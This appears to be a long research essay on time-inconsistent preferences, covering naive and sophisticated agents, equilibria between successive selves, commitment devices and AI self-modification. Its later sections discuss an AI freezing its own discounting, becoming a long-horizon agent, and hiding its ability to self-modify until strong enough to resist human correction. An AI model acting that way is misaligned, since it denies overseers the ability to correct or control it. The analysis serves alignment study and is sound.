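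This damage occurs only when the costs come before the benefits. When the benefits come first, a naive agent acts too early instead. Given a free ticket for one of the same four films, it skips the first two, planning to see the best one. On the third Saturday it compares 8 now with 13 at half weight, which is 6.5, and takes the 8. This is its only mistake, since it was right to skip the first two films, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that the loss from such a mistake becomes small as β approaches 1. The agent's false confidence in its later selves even helps it here by giving it a reason to wait.

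### Knowing oneself a little

People are seldom completely naive about their own habits. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) introduced an agent that knows it will favour the present but underestimates how much. Its true bias is β, but it believes its later selves will have a milder bias, β̂, between β and 1. If β̂ = β the agent is sophisticated, and if β̂ = 1 it is fully naive.

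In the lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) works out how each degree of partial naivety affects the report, with the true β fixed at 1/2.

| Believed bias β̂ | What the first self expects if it waits | When the agent writes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 or more | The second self will write | Fourth Saturday | 13 |
| From about 0.615 to 0.625 | The second self will wait and the third will write | First Saturday | 3 |
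| From 0.5 to about 0.615 | The second self will write | Second Saturday | 5 |

An agent that believes β̂ = 0.7 is well aware of its weakness but behaves exactly like a fully naive one. In the narrow middle band of β̂, an agent that mispredicts itself slightly ends up with the lowest cost. Its first self wrongly expects the third to write the report at a cost of 8, which it discounts to 4, so it prefers to write the report immediately at a cost of 3.

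Below the middle band, the agent writes on the same day as a sophisticated one. Sarver proves that, for any fixed problem, a small enough error about β makes no difference to behaviour, but how small depends on the problem. Suppose β = 0.5, β̂ = 0.51, and the cost of a task grows by a factor of 1.98 per step. The agent expects its next self to compare a cost of 1 with 0.51 × 1.98, or about 1.01, and so to act at once. But the next self compares 1 with 0.5 × 1.98 = 0.99 and waits. After seven such delays, the cost has grown more than a hundredfold. Near-perfect self-knowledge is therefore safe only if neither other people nor the agent's environment can produce a problem that exploits the remaining error.

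Adding an option can stop a naive agent from acting at all. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with β = 0.6 and a fully naive agent that can complete only one of two tasks. The easy task takes no effort and yields a benefit of 11 at every later step, while the hard task takes an effort of 40 and yields 20 at every later step. With δ = 0.9, the agent values the easy task at 59.4 if done now, and the hard task at 68 if done now or 75.6 if done at the next step. It therefore plans to do the hard task at the next step, but it makes the same plan again at every step and never does either task. If the easy task were the only option, the agent would do it immediately. A less patient agent, with δ = 0.8, would do the easy task immediately even with both available. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, for any agent short of full sophistication and any menu it would act on, there is some further option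 that would stop it from acting.

### Does experience cure naivety?

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) describes a way for an agent that keeps breaking its plans to learn from doing so. The agent faces the same stopping problem repeatedly. After each round, it looks at what its selves did, assumes that they will do the same next time, and has each self choose its best action on that assumption.

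Applied to the report, the procedure takes two revisions.

| | Choices on the four Saturdays | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | wait, wait, wait, write | 13 |
| After one revision | write, write, wait, write | 3 |
| After two revisions | wait, write, wait, write | 5 |

The agent first learns that it always ends up writing on the last Saturday. Its first and second selves would then both rather write at once than leave the task until the last Saturday, when it has a cost of 13, even though they give that later cost only half weight. When the first self then learns that the second would write anyway, it goes back to waiting. A third revision changes nothing, because these are the choices of a sophisticated agent. The agent did better after the first revision than after the second, at least by total cost.

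Hu and Zhou prove that the procedure always ends in a sophisticated strategy, after at most T − 1 revisions if the last date is T steps after the first. The last self has no choice to make and the one before it faces a simple comparison, so both are right from the start. Each revision then corrects at least one more self, working backwards. The procedure can be slow. In one of their cases, with 100 dates and a reward that shrinks steadily with delay, an agent that tolerates only one step of delay needs 98 revisions, and one that tolerates nine needs 18.

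The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent knows what it would do at every step, including steps it never reaches. After one revision, the report-writer finishes on the first Saturday, so it never observes what its second self would do. The second is that the problem has a last date. Lattimore and Hutter's example has none, and there the same procedure cycles. Every self with a two-step horizon decides to stop at once when it sees that its later selves never stop. After that revision, every self sees that the later ones all stop, so it prefers to wait one step for the larger reward, and the agent returns to never stopping.

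Some false beliefs also survive any amount of experience. Asheim (2007), in *Procrastination, partial naivete, and behavioral welfare analysis*, considers a task that lowers utility by 1 when done and raises it by 5 one step later, with β = 1/2 and δ = 4/5. Doing it now is worth 1, doing it one step later 1.2, and doing it two steps later 0.96, so the agent wants to delay by exactly one step. If it believes that its later β will exceed 5/8, it expects the next self to act, and it waits forever, although each new self finds itself as biased as the last. Asheim proposes an agent that instead believes its present preferences have some chance of lasting into the next step, in which case it would carry out its plan. If it puts that chance at one half or more, it also delays forever, but events never contradict its belief, since it can attribute each failure to bad luck. But the agent has to be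 certain of the chance. If the chance is one half, ten failures in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand, and an agent with any doubt about the figure would start to revise it. Asheim grants that such certainty is extreme, though not irrational.

O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people learn slowly and rarely carry a lesson from one situation to another. Someone may know that their projects always run late and still be too optimistic about the current one. In *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020) present a model in which an agent can gradually become less naive as it comes to understand itself. They define naivety by behaviour. A naive agent may value having an option that it will later fail to choose. To detect this, an observer needs to know both which options the agent wants to keep open and which one it finally picks, because the final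 choice alone doesn't reveal what the agent expected.

### Stability through self-ignorance

A fully naive agent expects its later selves to carry out its plan, so it sees no use in a device that would force them to, and would not pay for one. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore treat people's use of Christmas clubs, which lock savings away until December, as evidence that those people foresee some of their own lapses.

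The same reasoning applies to an AI system that has a sliding horizon and plans naively. Even if it could rewrite its own preferences, this motive wouldn't lead it to change those of its later selves. Its short-sightedness would be stable, but only because it wrongly expects those selves to follow its plans. A log of its past decisions, or an accurate description of how it plans, could be enough to reveal the conflict. A developer who relied on this stability would be relying on the system not to notice the conflict, and more capable systems may be more likely to notice it. A system with strict episode myopia doesn't have this weakness, because its selves' indifference to one another doesn't depend on a mistake about themselves.

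Better self-knowledge does not always make an agent want to bind itself. In the report example, a contract could force the agent to write on the second Saturday, which is the first self's favourite plan. An agent with β̂ = 0.7 would pay nothing for this contract because it expects to write then anyway, although the contract would cut its eventual cost from 13 to 5. An agent in the narrow middle band would pay something because it expects its second self to refuse. A fully sophisticated agent would pay nothing because it knows its second self will write the report without being forced, to avoid leaving it until the last Saturday.

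## What does a sophisticated agent do when it cannot bind itself?

A sophisticated agent treats its later selves as other players, whose moves it can predict but not control. Because it cannot sign a binding contract or change its own preferences, it can influence its later selves only through the situation it leaves them in. *Me, myself and I* (Hernández and Possamaï, 2021) traces this idea to Strotz, who thought such an agent had to find "the best plan among those" that it would actually follow.

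### One player per time step

Lattimore and Hutter describe the agent's problem as a game with one player for each time step. The player at step k chooses only the action at step k. The players' actions together produce a single sequence of rewards, and each player values that sequence by its own weights.

If the game has a last step, the agent can solve it by backward induction, working from the end to the beginning. The last self has nobody after it, so it chooses whatever it likes best. The self before it knows how the last self would respond to each situation and chooses accordingly, and so on back to the first self.

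In the report-writing example, where each self gives later costs half weight, the fourth self has to write, at a cost of 13. The third compares a cost of 8 now with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits. The second knows that if it waits, the report will be written on the fourth Saturday, so it compares 5 with 6.5 and writes. The first knows the second will write, so it compares 3 with half of 5, which is 2.5, and waits. The agent therefore writes on the second Saturday.

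Game theorists call such a solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It specifies an action for every situation the agent could reach, including those it never will, and no self can do better, judged by its own weights, by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter describe it as a policy that the selves could agree on and would never have a reason to break. According to *Variance strikes back* (2025), which extends the approach to many competing agents, this definition is widely accepted when time comes in steps. Theorists have proposed several competing versions for continuous time.

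### A sure 8 instead of a possible 9

An equilibrium can leave every self worse off than it needed to be. Lattimore and Hutter's example has three dates. The first self weights them 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weights the last two 3 and 1. The first self can take a reward of 4 and end the game, or take 1 and pass the choice to the second self. The second self can then take 3 immediately, or take 1 immediately and 3 at the last date.

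| Course of action | Rewards at the three dates | Worth to the first self | Worth to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take 3 immediately | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then take 1 and wait for 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self would like to continue and have the second self wait, an outcome it values at 9. But the second self values taking the 3 immediately at 9 and waiting at only 6, so it would take the 3 and leave the first self with 5. The first self foresees this and takes the sure 8.

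Both selves lose as a result. If the second self could be trusted to wait, the first would get 9 instead of 8, and the second would get 6 instead of 0. The second self would gladly promise to wait, but when its turn came it would have no reason to keep the promise. A naive first self would have continued and ended up with 5, so foresight leaves the first self 3 better off and the second self 9 worse off.

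Now suppose the tempting reward of 3 at the second date shrinks to 1. The second self prefers to wait, because 6 is more than 3, so the first self continues and gets its 9. Both selves are better off because a reward has become smaller. The agent now chooses the sequence 1, 1, 3 over the sure 4, although it chose the 4 before and neither option has changed. An agent with one fixed set of weights would not change its ranking of two sequences because a third had become worse. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this example to prove that sophisticated behaviour is not just ordinary reward maximisation under a different set of weights.

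### Too many equilibria

Backward induction needs a last step to start from, but an equilibrium can exist even in a game that never ends. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one always exists if the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the value still to come approaches zero over time. They cut the game off after some number of steps, solve the shortened game backwards, and then move the cutoff later and later. Some of these solutions agree on more and more of the early steps, and the policy they approach is an equilibrium of the endless game.

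There may be several equilibria, however, and they can yield different rewards. In the stopping problem, where stopping at step t earns t/(t + 1), a naive agent with a two-step horizon delays forever, but a sophisticated agent with the same horizon stops. If it expects the next self to stop, it waits for the slightly larger reward. If it expects the next self to wait, it stops, because the present reward is the only one within its horizon. Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate, which gives exactly two equilibria. In one, the selves at odd steps would stop, so the agent stops at once and earns 1/2. In the other, the selves at even steps would stop, so it stops at the second step and earns 2/3. By the same reasoning, an agent with a horizon of 100 steps has 100 equilibria, with rewards ranging from 1/2 to 100/101.

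Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose between the two equilibria because it moves first. It would wait, and the second self would stop. But the second self could reason the same way and wait, hoping the third will stop for 3/4. If every self reasons this way, the agent again delays forever. They are surprised that how selves might settle on one equilibrium has been studied so little, and they see the problem as another reason to give agents time-consistent preferences.

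Hernández and Possamaï cite a result by Vieille and Weibull that endless problems with non-exponential discounting typically have several solutions with different payoffs. Some endless games also have equilibria in which later selves reward or punish what earlier selves did.

When there is a last date, backward induction gives more than one answer only if some self is indifferent between two actions. Skalse and Abate show that this indifference can matter to an earlier self. In their example, an agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 can take a reward of 1/2 now or go on. If it goes on, its next self chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one step later. The next self values both at 1, so it could choose either. But the first self values the 1 at 1/2 and the 2 at 2/3, so it would prefer the next self to wait for the 2.

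One sophisticated policy is to go on and wait for the 2. Another is to take the 1/2 now, expecting the next self to take the 1, which is worth no more than 1/2 to the first self. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at each step to decide which policy to follow. Going on is then worth 7/12 on average, but the agent still takes the 1/2 half the time, so this mixture of two sophisticated policies is not itself sophisticated. Skalse and Abate point out that, as a result, no single table of scores for actions can pick out all the sophisticated policies, although such a table can pick out all the ordinary optimal ones.

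An agent without memory may also have to randomise. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent with the same discounting can go up or down. Going up earns 1 and has a 99% chance of bringing the agent back to the same choice two steps later; otherwise the game ends. Going down leads to a reward of 100 after 29 steps, which is worth 3.33 now. If the agent will always go up, then going up is worth about 3.01, so it would rather go down. If it will go down next time, then going up first is worth about 4.1, so it would rather go up.

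Skalse and Abate conclude that every sophisticated policy in this example involves chance, but their proof covers only policies that treat every visit alike. An agent that counts its visits could go down on every 34th visit and up on all others. On a 34th visit, going up would mean waiting another 34 visits for the next descent, which makes it worth 3.326, just less than going down. On any other visit the next descent is closer, and going up is worth more than 3.333. This policy is therefore an equilibrium without randomness. Such an equilibrium is to be expected from Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which concerns agents that remember their whole history.

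### Learning to be sophisticated

Many reinforcement learning methods use a shortcut: they calculate the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. This fails if the next self weighs the remaining dates differently, because the present self needs a value based on its own weights. Cao and Wang (2026) observe in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that earlier learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting mainly searched for the plan that is best as judged at the start, which is the resolute agent's plan.

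*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) presents an algorithm that searches for the sophisticated agent's policy. It tracks separately how each self would value later rewards, and improves the selves' choices one at a time, from the last step back to the first. Lesmana and Pun prove that the algorithm ends in a subgame-perfect equilibrium in problems with a last step.

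Cao and Wang study problems without a last step. Their algorithm repeatedly recalculates each self's best response to the current policy, with a small bonus for randomising. It quickly approaches an equilibrium if the agent discounts the future strongly enough, but it can fail when discounting is weak. In one example with two states, it eventually alternates between two policies, even though the problem has only one equilibrium once the bonus is included. Hu and Zhou's procedure cycles in a similar way in the stopping problem. Reducing the bonus in Cao and Wang's algorithm brings the equilibrium with the bonus closer to an equilibrium of the original problem, but weakens their guarantee that the algorithm will converge.

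Cao and Wang's algorithm requires a model of the environment, but Lesmana and Pun also derived versions of theirs that learn from sampled experience. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) also trained their algorithm by trial and error, in continuous-time problems. It came close to the known solutions of two investment problems. In the one with non-exponential discounting, the learned policies varied noticeably more from run to run than policies trained under exponential discounting. All these researchers designed their algorithms to solve the game between selves.

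### When foresight pays

Foresight protects an agent well against mounting costs but poorly against temptation. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) represents a task as a network of points joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The agent has to get from the start to the goal, and it perceives any immediate cost as b times its actual size, where b is greater than 1. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 1/b and δ = 1.

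If a sophisticated agent perceives the cost of its immediate step as b times the true cost, it never incurs more than b times the cost of the cheapest route. The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose the claim holds from every later point. If the agent takes the first step of the cheapest route, it perceives that step as b times its true cost, and its later selves incur at most b times the minimum cost from there. The perceived cost of this option is therefore at most b times the cheapest total. The agent chooses the option with the lowest perceived cost, so the perceived cost of its choice is also within this bound, and the true cost is no greater than the perceived cost.

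With β = 0.9, a sophisticated agent's cost is therefore at most about 11% above the minimum. A naive agent with the same β let the cost of a task grow more than a hundredfold when each delay added only 10%. Kleinberg and colleagues show that an agent that underestimates its bias can do as badly as a fully naive one. If an agent overestimates its bias, believing it to be a larger value b′, its cost is at most b′ times the minimum. An agent that is unsure of its bias should therefore assume the bias is large if it wants to limit its worst-case cost.

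The comparison is reversed when the agent is collecting rewards. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example, the agent has a free ticket to one of four successive films, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is again 1/2. The naive agent sees the third film. The sophisticated agent reasons backward from its last self, which would see the film worth 13. The third self would use the ticket because it prefers 8 now to half of 13. The second self expects this and prefers 5 now to half of 8. The first self expects the second to use the ticket and prefers 3 now to half of 5, so the agent sees the worst film. Each self has less reason to wait because it expects the next one to use the ticket.

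The loss can be much larger than this. Suppose b = 2 and a reward of 1 grows by a factor of 1.9 at each of ten steps, until it reaches 613. The sophisticated agent takes the 1 immediately. The naive agent keeps expecting to wait until the end, gives in one step early, and gets 323. Kleinberg and colleagues derive these general limits:

| | When the agent is paying costs | When the agent is collecting rewards |
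|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Pays at most b times the minimum | Its share of the best total can shrink exponentially with the number of steps |
| Naive | Its cost, relative to the minimum, can grow exponentially with the number of steps | Collects at least 1/b of the best total |

Even with costs, foresight can make an agent worse off. Take b = 2 and a job whose main part costs 100 today. Finishing it then costs 1 tomorrow or 1.9 the day after. The agent can instead leave the whole job until tomorrow, when it costs 201.8. The naive agent expects to finish tomorrow, so starting today feels like 200 + 1 = 201, and it starts. Tomorrow it puts off the finishing, which brings its total cost to 101.9. The sophisticated agent foresees this delay, so starting today feels like 201.9, slightly more than 201.8. It therefore leaves the whole job until tomorrow and incurs almost twice the naive agent's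 total cost, because of a delay that would have added only 0.9.

A larger prize can also deter a sophisticated agent. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, again with b = 2, the first stage of a task costs 3, and the second costs 3 if done at the next step or 5 if done one step later.

- For a prize of 9, the agent does the task. Its last self would refuse to pay 5, which feels like 10, so the second self can't put the work off and pays 3. To the first self, the whole task feels like 6 + 3 = 9, which the prize just covers.
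- For a prize of 10, the last self would be willing to pay the 5, so the second self would leave the work to it. The task now feels like 6 + 5 = 11 to the first self, which refuses to start.
- For a prize of 11, the agent starts again, but it pays 8 in total instead of 6.

The guarantee about costs applies only to agents that give extra weight to the present step. An agent with a sliding horizon ignores any cost beyond that horizon, however large, even if it knows that a later self will bear it. Under strict episode myopia, the present self gives later episodes no weight, so if it considers only what its actions cause, it acts the same whether it is naive or sophisticated about those episodes.

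### The way round the donut shop

A sophisticated agent can sometimes keep its later selves away from a temptation by taking a different route. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulate two hyperbolic discounters looking for somewhere to eat in a small grid of streets. From where they start, both prefer the vegetarian café to the donut shop. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to the café, which passes a donut shop, and when she gets close she goes into the shop. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

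To decide what to do now, each planner simulates the choices it will make later. The two differ only in the delay they use to discount those simulated choices. Alice's program measures the delay from now, as if she would still see the choices the way she does now. Beth's resets the delay to zero at each simulated step, because each later self will treat its own moment as the present.

An observer who assumed that Beth always takes the best route to what she wants might conclude that she enjoys long walks. Evans and colleagues showed people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain detours like hers. People rated avoiding temptation highest among the explanations they were given. Without that background, other explanations become plausible, such as that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

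An agent that takes a sensible route may still be strongly biased. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' networks, agents with b = 1 and b = 10 both take the lowest-cost route, while an agent with b = 2 takes a worse one. The agent with b = 10 avoids the worse route because it knows that, once there, it would put off a cost of 5 until it had grown to 49. The agent with b = 2 knows it would incur the cost of 5 without delay, so it takes the worse route.

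Beth's solution requires a route to the café that avoids the donut shop. If every route passed the shop, she would walk past it only if she valued the café enough to resist. Otherwise she would go straight to another donut shop slightly closer to where she started.

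## When would an earlier self bind later ones, and what would the bound agent want?

Beth would not need a detour if she could have the donut shop locked before she set out. She would then be binding her later selves, which means restricting their options or changing their preferences. Strotz opened his paper with the lines of the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz thought that people often bind themselves, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for their later selves, and that they will pay to do so. He drew his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

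Foreseeing a later wish does not by itself give anyone a reason to bind themselves. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) compares two hotel guests who both know that they will want to watch a film that night. One makes sure that the room has a television. The other asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected. In Schelling's words, the second guest's attitude is "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." A person ordinarily manages their changing moods impartially, but in the second guest's case no one does this, and the selves take turns in command while caring what the others do. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) gives other examples of binding, including people who had their jaws wired shut and a company dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at 9:30, soon after breakfast, and served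 only what had been ordered.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political theorist Jon Elster (2000) became more doubtful about self-binding in politics after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but close to the truth, and noted that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears. If successive selves count as different agents, the objection applies to a single person too, since an earlier self always binds someone else. A later self whose options have shrunk still wants what it wanted before, so it has a reason to look for a way out that it would not have if its preferences had been changed instead.

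### A savings account with a lock

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested whether people would accept a restriction on access to their savings that came with no other benefit. Working with a rural bank in the Philippines, they surveyed 1,777 current and former clients. A month later, the bank offered a new savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened one could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or a total they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one.

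Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28.4%) accepted; 140 chose a date and 62 chose an amount. For a small fee, 167 also took a locked coin box that only the bank had the key to. After twelve months, average savings in the group offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to the control group, a gain of 81 percentage points relative to savings before the experiment. The average includes people who never opened an account.

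The survey had also asked people to choose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Women who were more impatient about choices in the near future than about the same choices further off were more likely to open the account. The pattern among men was similar but not statistically significant. Ashraf and colleagues point out that such answers might also reflect uncertainty about the future, or noise, but neither would make people want to restrict access to their own savings. The account may also have helped in other ways, such as by labelling the money for a particular purpose. Nearly half of those who opened one were saving for a celebration such as Christmas or a local fiesta.

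Most people who received the offer turned it down, and it is hard to tell why. They might have had consistent preferences, wanted to keep their money within reach, or failed to foresee that they would spend it. J-PAL (2021), a poverty research centre, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations and concluded that no single design of commitment account suits everyone.

Another Philippine trial, *When Commitment Fails*, let clients choose their own penalty for missing a regular instalment. On average, the offer again led to a large increase in bank savings. In theory, though, this choice is risky for people who underestimate their bias. Suppose that saving costs 10 at the next step and brings 13 later. The agent's true β is 0.5, but it expects its next self to have a β of 0.7. It then expects that self to value the benefit at 9.1, just short of the cost, so a penalty of 1 seems enough. In fact the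 next self values the benefit at 6.5, and only a penalty above 3.5 would make it save. It pays the penalty of 1 and saves nothing, so the agent would have been better off without the contract.

### What binding is worth

The value of binding is the first self's payoff from the best plan it can commit to, minus its equilibrium payoff without commitment, both calculated using the first self's weights. This value cannot be negative if the agent can commit to any plan, because it could always commit to what it would have done anyway.

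The table applies this definition to problems from earlier sections. Costs count as negative payoffs. In the last three rows, every later date has half the weight of the present.

| Problem | Bound | Sophisticated, unbound | Value of binding | Naive, unbound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym membership | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Report due within four Saturdays | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| One ticket, four improving films | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
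| Reward growing 1.9-fold for ten steps | 307 | 1 | 306 | 161 |

In the three-date game where the first self took a sure 8 for fear of getting 5, a binding promise by the second self would have given the first self 9, so binding was worth 1 to it.

A naive agent would gain from binding its later selves in all four rows, but it wouldn't give up any reward to do so. A sophisticated agent will give up any amount of reward up to the full value of binding, which is greatest when a reward keeps growing and every self is tempted to take it early.

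When a problem has several equilibria, the value of binding depends on which one the agent expects. In the stopping problem with a two-step horizon, the first self's best plan earns 2/3. Binding is worth 1/6 if the unbound agent would stop at once for 1/2, and nothing if it would stop at the second step anyway.

Strotz was surprised by how seldom people bind themselves, and attributed this to risk and uncertainty. People also pay to keep their options open, and the value of doing so can quickly outweigh the benefits of a contract. In the gym example, suppose the agent will learn with probability p, after paying the fee, that exercise would do it no good. A contract that forces it to exercise regardless is worth −1 − 8 + 10(1 − p), or 1 − 10p, to the first self, which falls to zero when p is one in ten. A contract that releases the agent if it learns exercise would be useless is worth 1 −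 2p, which stays positive until p reaches one half. The Philippine bank included exceptions of this kind, for medical emergencies, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but nobody used them in the first six months.

Such exceptions work only if someone can list them in advance, which is difficult when an agent faces many different situations. An agent that could change its later selves' preferences would not need the list.

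### Freezing

Miller and Yampolskiy consider an AI that discounts hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + t) on a reward t steps away, and that can rewrite its own preferences. Left alone, each new self would start again from t = 0. They propose that the agent replace the weight with

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of steps since the change. This is freezing, in which later selves keep the weights that the present self gives to each date. The reward at the fifth date after the change, for example, has weight 1/6 at the moment of the change, when t = 5 and m = 0. Three steps later t = 2 and m = 3, and the weight is still 1/6. The agent now passes Lattimore and Hutter's proportionality test.

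If the agent freezes itself just before buying the gym membership, its next self has m = 1. Exercising now has weight 1/2 and the benefits have weight 1/3, so exercising is worth −8 + 10 = +2, and the agent does it because it prefers to. If it had learned that exercise would do no good, it would go home. Freezing is therefore as valuable as a contract with every sensible exception, but nobody has to write the exceptions down.

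The frozen agent also grows more patient. At m steps after the change, the weight of the next step relative to the present one is (1 + m)/(2 + m), which is 1/2 when m = 0, 10/11 when m = 9 and 100/101 when m = 99. Offered 100 now or 105 at the next step, the agent values the later reward at 52.5 when m = 0, about 95 when m = 9 and about 104 when m = 99, so it waits only in the last case. It becomes more patient because it keeps the preferences of the first self, which heavily favoured its own present over the next step but hardly distinguished between step 99 and step 100.

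Strotz noticed something similar in people sixty years before AI researchers had systems that could plausibly rewrite themselves. He wrote that when someone commits in advance to a savings plan, they divide their money among future dates according to the "lower, but more level portion" of the discount function. This is also the main effect of freezing.

Like Miller and Yampolskiy, Demski (2012) concluded in *A hypothesis concerning discounting* that an agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbolic discount curve to one point in time, and its discounting would flatten out over the rest of its life. Demski added that the selves could also agree if the present self accepted its later selves' preferences, including their steep discounting, much as people do when they resolve to live in the present. On this view, an agent might end up with almost any degree of patience, depending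 on other influences.

Miller and Yampolskiy deny that the present self could choose, for its own reasons, to let its later selves follow their own weights. If it really preferred that, those weights would already be part of its present preferences and there would be no conflict. Acceptance, unlike freezing, would therefore change what the hyperbolic agent wants rather than help it get what it wants. Schelling's first hotel guest shows that people often do want their later preferences to prevail, though this guest had no conflict to resolve. Demski's alternative is therefore more plausible as a description of habit, upbringing or training than as something a hyperbolic agent would work out and then do to itself.

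### What each kind of agent becomes

The same procedure works for any set of weights. Every later self gets the first self's weights on the remaining dates.

| Type | First self's weights on dates 1, 2, 3, 4 | Second self's weights on dates 2, 3, 4 once frozen | What the agent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | The same agent as before |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | Ever more patient |
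| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 | 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 | An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 |
| Sliding horizon, H = 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | An agent with an end date after date 2 |
| Fixed end date, after date 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | The same agent as before |
| Strict episode myopia | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | An agent with no preferences about what is still to come |

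Freezing changes a hyperbolic agent's conduct most over the long run. At the moment of the change, a reward loses half its value if it comes one step later. After m steps, halving a reward's value takes a delay of 1 + m steps, so an agent with m = 99 looks about a hundred times further ahead than it did at first. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also add up without limit, so the distant future as a whole outweighs any finite stretch of the near future. The sum grows slowly, and the first million steps together have only about 14 times the weight of the present. A frozen agent would act consistently on these weights, whereas an unfrozen one would not, because each new self favours its own present again. Of the types in the table, this is the clearest case of a short-sighted agent that would turn itself into a long-horizon one, with a single stable objective that spans many episodes.

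A quasi-hyperbolic agent that binds its later selves changes only once. Its first self still gives extra weight to its own present, but later selves do not, so after the first step the agent discounts exponentially, with γ equal to the old δ. Strotz described the same pattern in people who resolve to start saving next month or say that "the next one is the last one." How far ahead the bound agent looks depends entirely on δ. With δ = 0.9, a reward loses half its value with about every seven steps of delay, and this rate stays the same as the agent ages.

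An agent that always looks 100 steps ahead wants its later selves to count rewards up to the hundredth step and none after it, so binding them replaces its sliding horizon with a fixed end date. In the stopping problem, it would then stop at the hundredth step and collect 100/101. After that date, its preferences favour no action over any other, so its behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties.

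This agent would be as content with a temporary change as with Miller and Yampolskiy's formula, because the first self doesn't care what happens after the hundredth date. If the change lapsed then, the next self would have a sliding horizon again and could freeze it for another hundred steps. The agent would then divide time into blocks of 100 steps and count rewards only up to the end of the current block, which is strict episode myopia with episodes the agent has created itself.

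An agent that is strictly myopic from the start gains nothing by binding its later selves unless Monday's reward depends on what Tuesday's self does. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that takes 1 from the current episode's reward and adds 10 to the previous episode's. Tuesday's self has no reason to press it, at least if it considers only what its act causes, but Monday's self would give up as much as 10 in reward to make it do so. An overseer could create the same incentive by rewarding the system today for a verifiable change in how it will behave tomorrow. Cooperation with other selves is a separate motive for self-modification.

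Binding Tuesday's self would not give it a longer horizon. Monday's self wants it to press the button and does not care what else it wants. If an overseer is providing the reward, the later self will want whatever the overseer has rewarded.

### Why an agent might leave itself alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AI with inconsistent preferences might not change them, at least at first. The simplest is that its developers might have locked its preferences. This reason applies only while the lock holds, and the AI would still have a motive to change its preferences.

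An agent might also dislike changing its preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an agent to someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but is sometimes annoyed that such people put strangers before their families. This person might not want to remove the annoyance, because doing so would alter too much else about them. An AI's discounting could be similarly linked to its other goals. If so, the agent would have a reason not to freeze, but it would still freeze if binding were worth more to it than avoiding the change, and the gains from binding are very large in some problems.

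Another reason is that the agent may have other ways to bind its later selves, such as leaving them with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information. A later self that knew what its predecessor wanted, and that its predecessor had been much better at making decisions, might follow the old plan for fear of making a bad mistake. But like a rigid contract, this method works badly if later selves will meet more situations than the earlier one can provide for, because they will need the intelligence it took away. The method also makes the agent worse at everything else, so a capable agent that could freeze its weights instead would rarely choose it.

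Two of the reasons concern timing. An AI under human control might hide its ability to modify itself until it was strong enough to resist correction. It might also have something more urgent to do. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AI so eager to claim the resources of an expanding universe that it would not spare the few nanoseconds the change would take. The drawback of waiting is that the self that finally makes the change will freeze its own weights, not those of the self that decided to wait.

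The delay could also last much longer than the agent intends. Suppose the change takes an effort of 1 and the agent gives later dates half weight. The effort then counts as only 0.5 if the agent puts the change off until the next step, so it will wait if it loses less than 0.5 from one more step of unfrozen behaviour. Its next self faces the same choice. An agent that knows about its bias but underestimates it could keep planning to make the change at the next step, like O'Donoghue and Rabin's agent that never starts either of its two tasks.

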